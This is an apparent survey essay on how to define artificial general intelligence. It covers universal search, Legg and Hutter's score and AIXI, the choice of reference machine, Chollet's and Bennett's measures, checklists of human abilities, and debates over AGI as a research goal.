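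The release also departs from the theory, whose theorems assume a checker that is always right and available throughout the search. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results, and OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. For many of the others, the model or the researchers had to judge whether an argument was finished. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

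Formal checking can be slow, too. Maier reports that a blogger needed about four hours to rebuild the Lean proof of the November result on an Apple computer. At that rate, one such machine could check only about 2,000 complete proofs of that size in a year, so the model has to make very few wrong proposals.

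## Universal search judged as a definition of generality

A trained model is fast where its data help and may be very slow elsewhere. The guarantee for universal search holds for every checkable problem, which suggests an exact definition of generality. Call a system S general if, for every solver p, there is a constant c_p such that

T_S(x) ≤ c_p × T_p(x)

for every checkable problem x that p solves. T_S(x) and T_p(x) are the times that the system and the solver take, including the time to check the solution. The constant may depend on the solver, but it must be the same for all the problems that solver can handle. Universal search meets this definition with c_p = 4 × 2^(l(p)), where l(p) is the solver's length in bits.

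### What speaks for the definition

Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether humans are truly general, and that doubt applies to any definition of AGI that uses human ability as its standard. The universal search definition doesn't mention humans, and it doesn't need a list of tasks because it covers every problem with a checkable solution, including problems nobody has thought of.

Universal search also covers finding programs, since it needs only a verifier, whereas a universal Turing machine must be given the program. Achille and Soatto prove that a system that can find solutions this way can also simulate any Turing machine M. Running M confirms its output on a given input, so finding that output is a checkable problem that the system must be able to solve. They also show that no universal search system can be arbitrarily faster than another, because each is one of the solvers that the other's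 guarantee covers.

Levin thinks this kind of generality matters because it is one advantage humans have over insects. Insects' brains solve very complex problems with great efficiency, but people can also solve new problems, which evolution did not train our ancestors to solve. The variety of mathematical achievements suggests to him that people use methods that don't depend on the details of a particular problem.

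### Program search as an account of intelligence

Several writers have come close to proposing this definition. Łukasz Kaiser (2007), in *Program Search as a Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, thought intelligence was difficult to define mathematically and proposed studying the search for programs with specified properties instead. He argued that, by the Church–Turing thesis, every method of solving a problem is a Turing machine, and that a formula in logic can state what a good method must achieve. His basic algorithm goes through all programs and proofs, shortest first, until it finds a program and a proof that the program satisfies the formula. He concluded that a practical version would be a way to create AI, but accepted that, using the basic one, "even with the best computers we would have to wait very long".

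Some people in online forums have gone further and argued that some existing programs already count as AGI. Their example was OpenCog, an AI project whose software includes an evolutionary search over programs. They argued that such a search can adapt to any goal given enough processing power and time, and that AGI doesn't by definition require human-level ability. Opponents replied that AGI means a machine that can perform the intellectual tasks people perform. The two sides were using different definitions, but under the first, a program could count as an AGI even if nobody ever saw it succeed at anything difficult.

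The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, described all intelligence as "search over Turing machines". In his view, a more intelligent system simply has more computing power to search more and longer machines. He denies that there is any master algorithm and thinks that learning produces a vast number of solutions to special problems. As evidence, he notes that people can usually extract a small network from a large one that does a specific task just as well. He also thinks this explains why intelligence rarely evolves. In a stable environment, genes can encode a solution directly, so the animal doesn't need a slow and unreliable search. However, his description applies equally well to universal search and to the training of a neural network, so it cannot explain why one is so much faster than the other.

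Using universal search in a system commits a researcher to less than defining intelligence by it. *Gigamachine* (2017) notes that many AGI systems use a variant of it to find solutions. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015), which explains intelligence as the compression of information, rejects universal search as an account of intelligence, arguing that the idea is hard to turn into working models, that human intelligence doesn't fit into well-defined problems, and that the theory is too general to explain much. It also objects that AI should usually aim for reasonably good solutions rather than ideal ones. This last objection is weak against universal search, because a verifier can accept any solution that is good enough, such as any route under 500 kilometres.

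### A chess program that meets the definition

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces universal search by running two programs side by side to combine their strengths. If each program gets half the time, the pair takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone. An unequal split works too.

Take a strong chess program and give it 99 of every 100 steps, with the remaining step going to universal search. In a game of chess, the pair plays the chess program's moves. On a checkable problem, it prints the first output from either program that passes the verifier. If some solver p needs T steps, universal search alone would finish in fewer than 4 × 2^(l(p)) × T steps. With one step in every hundred, the pair finishes in fewer than

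100 × 4 × 2^(l(p)) × T = 400 × 2^(l(p)) × T

steps. The factor 400 × 2^(l(p)) is the same for every problem that p solves, so the pair is general by the definition.

If a chess program is paired with universal search, and universal search gets 1% of the steps, the pair plays chess about 1% slower than the original program. On other problems, universal search gets about 3 × 10^14 steps in a year on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. If a solver needs 1,000 steps, the bound guarantees success within that year only when the solver is at most 36 bits long, which is less than five typed characters. Anyone who used the pair would take it for a chess program. The pair would still meet the definition if universal search got only one step in a trillion.

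The definition also excludes systems that most people would call general. A machine that solved every problem people gave it as fast as the best specialised program, but stopped after a thousand years on any one problem, would fail the definition because some problems take longer than that.

A defender can reply that the pair is useless only because the constants are so large, and Levin doubts that they have to be. Suppose the search overhead for useful problems were only a factor of 1,000. Giving the search 1% of the time would raise that to 100,000, so a problem that takes the best solver a millisecond would take the pair less than two minutes. Such a pair would clearly be more than a chess program. This is a good reply, but it supports a different definition, one that limits the size of the constant.

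Russell and Subramanian faced a similar difficulty in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They argued that eventually reaching the right decision has little practical value, since a chess program could always choose the right move but take 10^50 times too long. Under their alternative, asymptotic bounded optimality, a program qualifies if, for some constant k, it would do at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses worst-case performance and applies only to sufficiently complex environments. They would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

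Their k must work against every rival, whereas c_p grows with the rival's length. Whether one modest constant can work against every rival is close to Levin's open question of whether there is a search that no algorithm can beat by a factor of ten on infinitely many cases. If such a search exists, the chess pair built from it would be within a factor of 1,000 of any rival on all but finitely many cases, but those exceptions could include every problem small enough for anyone to write down.

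A definition that required the factor to be below 2 but ignored additive constants would still accept algorithms that no one could use. *The New AI* notes that Hutter's proof-searching algorithm can bring the factor as close to 1 as desired, but with an additive constant that may be huge.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a solver depends on the reference machine. Suppose a designer changes the machine so that every program must begin with 100 zeros. Every solver becomes 100 bits longer, so its search overhead becomes 2^100, or about 10^30, times larger. Universal search on this machine still meets the definition just as well as universal search on a machine with very short codes for the best known methods of planning, factoring and proving theorems, although the second would be far more useful.

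Changing the reference machine changes the overhead by at most a factor of about 2^c, where c is the length of an interpreter. This factor is the same for all problems, so it doesn't affect the definition, but it can be as large as 10^3,010 for an interpreter of 10,000 bits. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which uses universal search to measure the difficulty of tasks, observes that on some reference machines every program below a certain length might have the desired properties. A system could exploit such a machine, but the upper bound for universal search in general would not change.

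Levin suspects that human brains have an efficient reference machine built in. As evidence, he notes that people mostly agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome, and can understand each other's taste when they disagree. If he is right, the choice of machine may not be arbitrary. But people could share a taste because they share an evolutionary history and similar schooling, and a shared language can still waste many bits. A definition that used human taste to choose the machine would also bring back the comparison with humans.

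### Tasks without a quick check

Much of what people want from AI has no quick verifier. For example, no known procedure can confirm that a letter of condolence is well written. Some tasks may have no mechanical check at all, and the Church–Turing thesis does not rule this out, because it implies only that a machine can carry out any mechanical check that exists. Kaiser argued from the thesis that a Turing machine can verify the correctness of a solution, so logic can specify every problem an intelligent agent will ever have to solve. That conclusion does not follow for tasks without a mechanical check. *The SP theory of intelligence* calls well-defined problems a "procrustean bed" for human intelligence.

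A person can act as the verifier, but universal search may produce up to a million different outputs before it reaches a 20-bit solver. Judging a million outputs at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take six years. A model trained to imitate that person's judgements would be faster, but the search would probably find outputs that the model wrongly accepts.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* adapts universal search to tasks with random outcomes, where checking is even harder because a single success proves little. Distinguishing a method that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes about 130 trials, if the risk of error is 5% either way. A computer can play 130 games in seconds, but testing a method that forecasts annual harvests would take 130 years of new harvests.

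An agent in an unfamiliar world faces a different problem, because it may have to live with the results of its failed attempts. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent's performance converges to the best possible in every computable world. For some ways of weighting future rewards, there is an agent whose average shortfall shrinks to zero, but no computer could run it.

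The difficulty arises even when an agent has only two levers to choose from. One pays $1 every time. The other pays nothing at first, but in some possible worlds it starts paying $3 from a certain day on. An agent that stops trying the second lever will miss any later change, while one that never stops will keep losing a dollar from time to time in the world where that lever never pays. If the agent keeps trying it but less and less often, its average loss shrinks toward zero, but it never reaches a point after which it always acts perfectly.

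Kaiser described an agent that searches for programs to explain its experience and claimed that, after some time, it would act optimally in any world that has a program and a provably optimal agent. The two levers are a counterexample. He assumed in his proof that the output of the true world will eventually distinguish it from every simpler possibility. In the example, an agent could get that evidence only by trying the second lever forever.

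Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* offers a partial replacement for the verifier. His agent AIXItl runs programs of up to l bits that choose actions and estimate their own future rewards. It considers only programs that can be proved, in a proof below a set length, never to overestimate those rewards. At each step it follows the program with the highest estimate. Each step can take up to about 2^l times as long as running one program. Hutter concludes that if some Turing machine can outperform humans, AIXItl can too, though it may need more computing time by a very large constant factor. He also notes that good programs may be unable to justify their estimates quickly, and that one program may have trouble continuing another's strategy in the middle of a chess game.

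The usefulness of such guarantees also depends on which competing programs they cover. An earlier version of Hutter's agent is better than any brute-force chess program if it gets 2^l times as much time. Hutter calls the agent practically useless, even ignoring the extra time, because a brute-force program with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

A more modest reply is to accept the restriction to checkable problems. These problems include formal mathematics and many tasks in programming and engineering, so a good definition of generality for them would be valuable. But it would cover only part of what people mean by AGI.

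### No learning between problems

Plain universal search does not learn from the problems it solves, so it would take as long on a sudoku it had already solved a thousand times as it did the first time. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and by that standard plain universal search would not be intelligent at all.

The definition can be partly defended by treating 1,000 sudokus as a single problem whose solution is a list of 1,000 completed grids. A program that learns from each grid and gets faster is one of the solvers for this problem, so universal search is at most a constant factor slower than that program over the whole series. This defense works only if all the sudokus are available at the start. If they arrive one at a time, whatever the learning program has learned so far counts as part of the program, and the constant grows as it learns.

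A better reply is that universal search can be part of a system that learns. Schmidhuber's OOPS reuses its earlier solutions. Kaiser proposed a system that uses part of its resources to look for a better program-search algorithm, then uses each improvement to look for the next. Achille and Soatto note that universal search can find a better search system on its own, but that in practice the constant is too large and learning has to reduce it. These systems could be far more useful than plain universal search. But a learner that runs universal search in the background is no more general by this definition than plain universal search, because the definition does not depend on the size of the constant.

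### Comparison with Turing completeness

Like Turing completeness, the definition based on universal search is exact and requires no list of tasks, and simple designs can satisfy it if memory is unlimited. It is more demanding because it also requires finding programs, but this adds little difficulty, since universal search is a short program that a programmer could install on an ordinary computer in an afternoon.

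The definitions based on Turing completeness and universal search are also exact for similar reasons. The first sets no limit on time, and the second sets no limit on constant factors. As a result, both include systems that are useless in practice and exclude competent systems that always stop after a fixed time.

### Low overhead on stated tasks

A repaired definition would limit the overhead and state the tasks on which the limit applies. Let μ be a task distribution, and let T_best(x) be the time that the fastest of a stated group of rival solvers takes on task x. A system S then has to satisfy

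P(T_S(x) ≤ c × T_best(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task x drawn from μ. With c = 100 and δ = 0.05, it may be at most 100 times slower than the best rival on tasks that make up at least 95% of the weight.

The definition has to specify the rival programs, because the fastest program for any single problem is one that already contains the answer. The best specialised programs in current use would be a reasonable choice. T_S should also include a share of the training time, or a system could do most of its work in advance without having it counted. For tasks without a quick verifier, people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success.

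The following invented figures compare the chess pair with a broader system. Each is the system's time divided by that of the best rival.

| Task | Chess pair | Broader system |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.01 | 50 |
| Timetabling | 10^15 | 20 |
| Factoring | 10^15 | 80 |
| Proving theorems | 10^15 | 30 |

If the four tasks have equal weight and c is 100, the broader system meets the limit on all of them and the pair meets it on only 25%. If c is 10, the pair still meets it on 25%, but the broader system meets it on none. If chess has 90% of the weight, the pair's share rises to 90%. Generality by this measure is a matter of degree and depends, as Majumdar argued, on the choice of tasks and limits, which universal search had seemed to avoid.

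In a related proposal, *Efficiency Theory* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the same ability across a variety of problems. The comparison is with the simplest method rather than the best one, so nobody has to know the best solver. However, the definition doesn't specify which problems to include. Kaiser suggested using experience to decide. Under this proposal, one program-search algorithm is more efficient than another if it is faster on all the problems in its history and on similar ones, meaning problems that a few simple changes can turn into problems from that history. Someone still has to choose which changes count as simple.

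*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) avoids weights by comparing systems in pairs. System A is more general than system B on a set of tasks if A reaches a threshold on more of them and at least matches B on the other tasks where B reaches it. A rule that requires a system to match its rival wherever the rival succeeds leaves many pairs unranked. Under such a rule, neither system in the table is more general than the other, because the broader one is slower at chess. The paper's definition also requires a set of tasks, by default those that humans do, would do or would benefit from.

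Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, looked for a range of tasks that doesn't depend on human interests. He considers universal search general but too costly, and recommends solving all simple problems before moving on to more complex ones. His test uses every string that a program of up to L bits can print within a time limit. If x is the string, p the program a system finds for it and p° the best program under the limit, the score is

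(|x| − |p|) / (|x| − |p°|),

where the bars stand for length in bits. For a 1,000-bit string whose best program has 100 bits, a system that finds a program of 400 bits scores 600/900, or about 0.67. Researchers can raise L as the average score approaches 1. This is a clear measure of progress at compression, but it still depends on the reference machine and on a decision to give all these strings equal weight.

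A definition that treats generality as a matter of degree can still identify important differences. *General intelligence* calls it a fallacy to argue that because no intelligence is perfectly general, it is unremarkable that humans can learn so much more than chimpanzees. Humans would far outperform chimpanzees on almost any broad selection of tasks that requires learning new subjects.

The repaired definition does not determine whether AGI is one capability or a collection of skills. If Branwen is right, low overhead across many tasks comes from many special solutions. A bundle of a thousand specialised programs could do as well as a single flexible learner on a thousand known tasks. Testing both on tasks their developers had not seen would distinguish them better.

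## Definitions that score an agent across tasks

A definition of general intelligence can score any agent by what it achieves, whatever algorithm it uses. The best-known exact version is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). *Universal Intelligence* condenses experts' informal definitions of human intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Its formula defines each part of that phrase mathematically.

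### Legg and Hutter's score

On each turn, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. The agent learns its goal from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats, so it doesn't need to understand language.

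The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = ∑ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, including environments with random events. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), in the same way as in Everitt and colleagues' task distribution.

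Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because intelligent people prefer simpler explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next, and that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, every agent succeeds in it.

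Here is a toy case with three environments, a chess program and a simple learner. All the figures are invented.

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the button that pays | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 0.025 + 0.006 + 0.001 = 0.032, and the learner scores 0.225 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.275. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a learner that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation. The rules of chess actually take far more than ten bits to describe. An environment of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^−301, so excelling at one complex task adds almost nothing to an agent's score.

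The basic learner cannot learn to alternate buttons because it doesn't relate its action to the one before, but a version with a longer memory can. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn, while climbing gives none until the ride down. Climbing and sliding gives about five times as much reward over two turns as resting, but only an agent that looks two steps ahead will choose it. Legg and Hutter expected each of these improvements to raise the score. They were less sure how well people would score, since human brains are specialised for human senses, and suspected that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

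### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and weights each by 2^(−K(μ)). It works out the rewards every possible course of action would bring in each environment, then takes the action with the highest expected total.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if one could, working through all possible futures would take far too long.

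Computable agents can still come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) with an agent that looks up AIXI's action in a table covering every possible history of the first k steps. After that the agent can do anything, because the remaining rewards count for very little. If the environment can respond in four ways at each step, a table for 20 steps has more than 300 billion entries, and no general method exists for filling it in. The agent would score almost as well as AIXI without reasoning. The formula also ignores time and memory, so taking a century for each move wouldn't lower an agent's score.

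### How the reference machine changes the score

K(μ) depends on the reference machine. Suppose a new machine produces chess from the one-bit program "1" and runs every other program from its old code with a 0 in front. Chess now has a complexity of 1 bit, and the two button games have complexities of 3 and 5 bits. The chess program's score rises to 0.516 and the learner's falls to 0.138, which reverses their ranking even though no description grew by more than one bit.

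Leike and Hutter prove that such reversals can be almost total. Whatever first action AIXI takes when built for one machine, some computable world gives no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. On a second machine that gives this world nearly all the weight, the same AIXI scores close to 0 while the best agent scores close to 1. They also prove that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

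The choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. One possible world is normal as long as the agent follows a fixed routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If AIXI's machine gives this world 99% of the weight, AIXI expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from any departure, so it keeps to the routine whenever it expects more than that from doing so. Experience never corrects the belief, because this world and the normal one look identical to an agent that follows the routine. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will keep getting a third of the bits right, while coin flips would get half.

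A badly chosen machine is less of a problem for pure prediction than for an agent. It causes only a limited number of extra forecasting errors because a forecaster sees the right answer after every forecast, while an agent sees only the results of the action it took.

Excluding the bad machines is not easy. In the example with the 99% threat, programs from the normal machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the bad one. A rule could require short interpreters in both directions, but someone would still have to choose the machine to compare with. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the average he relied on does not exist.

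*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration reduces the problem. An agent, for example, could pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and act on it for a while. But the exploring agent that Leike and Hutter give as an example has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also changes only the agent, so an evaluator can still choose a machine on which the agent's first move is fatal.

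### Hutter's case for keeping the formula

Hutter co-wrote these negative results and still thinks the theory could serve as a "gold standard for AI" if people treat it as relative to a reference machine. The results help with choosing that machine by identifying some that a natural choice should exclude.

He and Legg had already argued that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that a program could exploit, although nobody can fully check this. If they had defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. He and Legg argue that researchers should likewise define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for better ways to estimate it.

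This is a good argument against treating a benchmark as the definition, but the comparison supports Hutter less than it seems to, because an agent's score depends on the reference machine, while whether an infinite sequence is random does not. Even among the simple learners, a longer memory is an advantage only under suitable weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else.

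### Efficiency at learning

Legg and Hutter's formula gives no separate credit for learning from little experience. Chollet made that the centre of his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In simplified form, a system that reaches the required level of skill at a task scores

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The difficulty is high if the practice examples give away little of the solution. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system contained from the start, and experience is the relevant information it gained from practice. Suppose two systems master a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One had prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 2. The other needed 0.5 and 0.7, and scores 0.5.

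Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet's quantities therefore cannot be calculated in general and depend on a reference machine. His benchmark controls them indirectly. Its designers leave out the cultural knowledge that a model would usually rely on, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But no one can be sure how much of a puzzle's solution was already in a model's training data. Chollet's formula also omits computing time, though ARC Prize publishes prices alongside scores, such as $26,000 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

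Bennett's more basic objection is that both definitions treat intelligence as a property of software. Success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the surroundings. If someone swaps the cables to a robot's left and right motors, its navigation program will steer it into walls, even though the code is unchanged. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

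He prefers Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and applies it to the whole system. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task B can and more. The comparison includes how much data and energy each needs. An AGI is then a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows.

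Bennett also doubts that the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to work in new situations. He recommends choosing the one that restricts behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. In experiments on binary arithmetic, hypotheses chosen this way generalised 110% to 500% better than the simplest ones. If the advantage holds far beyond arithmetic, it weakens the case for weighting environments by description length.

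Bennett's definition, like the pairwise comparison that Jiang and colleagues proposed, avoids task weights but leaves many systems unranked. The standard of a human scientist also needs a test, and Bennett's survey does not give a passing score.

### Breadth and difficulty

A single score may not show whether an agent does a few hard things or many easy ones. In the 2021 paper *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues sort tasks by difficulty and record how often an agent succeeds at each level. They then measure the agent's capability, which is how far up the difficulty scale its successes extend in total, and its generality, which is how evenly those successes cover the tasks below that point.

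Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty with ten tasks each. One agent solves all the tasks on the three easiest levels and none on the other two. Another solves six tasks on every level. They are equally capable because each solves 30 tasks, but the first is more general because it solves everything up to its limit. A third agent that solves only the ten easiest tasks is as general as the first but much less capable. On this account, a developer could make an agent more capable without making it more general.

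The result depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. If difficulty is measured by how many people fail a task, multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally is very hard and recognising a cup is easy, so a calculator solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. If difficulty is measured by how much computation universal search needs to find a program for the task, multiplication may be easier than recognising a cup.

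He also worked with David Dowe on a practical test related to Legg and Hutter's score. The AGI Society describes the test as a series of automatically generated interactive environments, suitable for agents of very different speeds and abilities.

### Checklists of human abilities

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems against human performance. It classifies each system as narrow or general and separately rates how well it performs on a scale of five levels. A system at the lowest level, "emerging", performs about as well as an unskilled person. The next three levels require it to match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level requires it to outperform everyone. The paper placed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the top level as a narrow system, and the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level as general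 systems.

*Levels of AGI* did not specify exactly which tasks a general system must handle. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, sees the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues as building on that paper by replacing "a wide range" of tasks with a list. The checklist has ten areas, each worth ten points.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
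| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These are still the newest published scores. The project's website listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its figures from the same table. These scores are too old to show how close current models are to 100%.

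Each area consists of smaller tests. The speed area has ten, worth a point each, and GPT-5 earned its three points for reading, writing and arithmetic. The checklist describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers, but evaluators have to judge the results themselves and may disagree.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the checklist with taking its areas from an existing theory. Anyone who wanted to drop an area after seeing a favourite model fail it would have to revise the definition openly. But the paper notes that covering ten areas is different from transferring skills to new conditions.

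The areas also overlap. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when given the puzzles as text. Poor vision may therefore account for some of the points they lose on reasoning. It also lowers their vision and working memory scores, so one weakness can count three times even though the areas are weighted equally.

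The weights have attracted the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with no ability to retain new information could be generally intelligent, however well it scores on speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an ordinary average, which lets strong areas make up for failing ones. Under a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5 would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could reach 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

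Other researchers have derived very different weights from the same branch of psychology. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect results in language, vision, reasoning and mathematics but no body would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out because they want to measure the mind alone.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses data to decide how much weight each test gets. It compares 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and finds that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation. On a scale based on that factor, where 100 is only the best score in the sample, GPT-4 scores 58 and both o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 score 100. People still choose the tests, however, and these five don't cover hearing, vision or long-term memory.

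Khoja, who helped write the checklist, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He thought that ordinary engineering would fill most of the gaps but that long-term memory needed a breakthrough. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in those dates.

### How the definitions differ

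| Definition | What fixes the task weights | Whether cost counts | Threshold or degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Description length on a chosen reference machine | No | Degree |
| Chollet | The researcher's choice of tasks and their value | Prior knowledge and experience do, computing time does not | Degree, with AGI at human efficiency |
| Bennett | No weights; a system must do everything its rival does | Data and energy do | Partial ranking, with AGI at the level of a human scientist |
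| Hernández-Orallo | The choice of tasks and of a measure of difficulty | Only if difficulty includes it | Two separate degrees |
| *Levels of AGI* | Left open | No | Five levels |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Equal shares for ten areas of human ability | Only speed, within one area | Degree, with AGI at 100% |

Because of these differences, the definitions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system matches an educated adult in all ten areas after training on most of the internet, and another can learn any new puzzle from three examples but knows no history and cannot see or hear. The first scores far higher on the checklist, but the second could score higher on Chollet's measure.

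Legg and Hutter's score comes closest to a definition that makes no reference to people, but it sets no threshold at which an agent becomes an AGI. Every definition in the table that does set a threshold bases it on human performance. So far, claiming that AGI has arrived, rather than that one system is more general than another, has required a comparison with humans.

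## Whether AGI can serve as a research goal

AGI might be a useful research goal even if it turns out to be a loose collection of skills. Doctors were trying to cure cancer long before anyone knew that the word covers more than a hundred diseases, and that vague goal still helped them decide which experiments were worth doing.

Whether AGI can serve as a research goal depends on what people use the term for, since a term can be good enough for choosing a direction and still be useless in a contract. A laboratory may use it to decide what to work on next, and an executive may use it to announce that the work is done. It may also appear in a contract or law to set when someone's rights or duties change.

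### The case against

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI is a poor choice even as a direction for research. They describe six "traps" that AI researchers already fall into, and argue that talk of AGI makes these traps worse.

One problem with AGI as a research goal is that it can create an illusion of consensus, since two laboratories that both say they are building AGI may want quite different things. Vague goals also lead to bad science, because a researcher who hasn't specified what would count as failure can present almost any result as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether human imagination resembles that ability.

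A goal that sounds technical can contain political or ethical choices, such as OpenAI's choice to define AGI by economic value. Incentives or luck can keep such a goal in place even when there are no good reasons for it. Few organisations can afford the computing power that current work on AGI requires, so those few choose the goals of a technology meant to affect everyone, and other people are excluded from the choice.

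The remaining trap is "generality debt", in which developers who advertise a system as general put off deciding what it is for, even though nobody can test it under normal operating conditions without knowing what those conditions are. The formal work on generality supports this criticism better than it supports the others, because every useful measure has needed someone to choose the tasks or their weights, and calling a system general only postpones that choice.

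The paper relies on examples and does not compare researchers who aim at AGI with researchers who don't. Since people also chase top scores on narrow benchmarks, it is hard to tell how much harm the term itself does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept that a disputed concept is not bad in itself. People disagree about what privacy means, for instance, and the disagreement helps the concept adapt to new technology. If so, the lack of an agreed definition is not enough to disqualify AGI.

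Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. For example, funders could spread computing power more evenly among different approaches. They cannot rule out that the field only needs a better definition of AGI, but they think "intelligence" and "generality" would still invite hype however carefully anyone defined them. If the field wants one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. Their main worry is that AGI draws attention away from what people need. It cannot be that AGI is vague, because the goal they suggest is at least as vague.

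The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared AGI with phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials gave off. The comparison fits if AGI means a single ingredient that a mind either has or lacks, as Ruthenis believes, but it fits less well if AGI means competence across a wide range of tasks, because some systems plainly have more of that than others. Phlogiston also led to some useful experiments. Joseph Priestley, who isolated oxygen in 1774, called it "dephlogisticated air".

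Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue that the vagueness of the term "AGI" benefits the people who use it. A company can raise money to build AGI without saying exactly what it will deliver, and later announce success by whichever definition suits it.

### A goal based on adaptation

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues start from LeCun's argument that humans only seem general to themselves. They propose that a goal for the whole field should be achievable and consistent, and that researchers should be able to measure progress towards it. In their view, Legg and Hutter's score sets an unachievable goal because no agent with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They consider the checklist of human abilities inconsistent because those abilities aren't general. They also argue that researchers can't measure progress towards the goal in OpenAI's charter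 because the list of valuable work keeps growing.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to perform best, so they recommend using different AIs to fold proteins and laundry. Training a system on several tasks can make it worse at each of them if the tasks compete for the same capacity.

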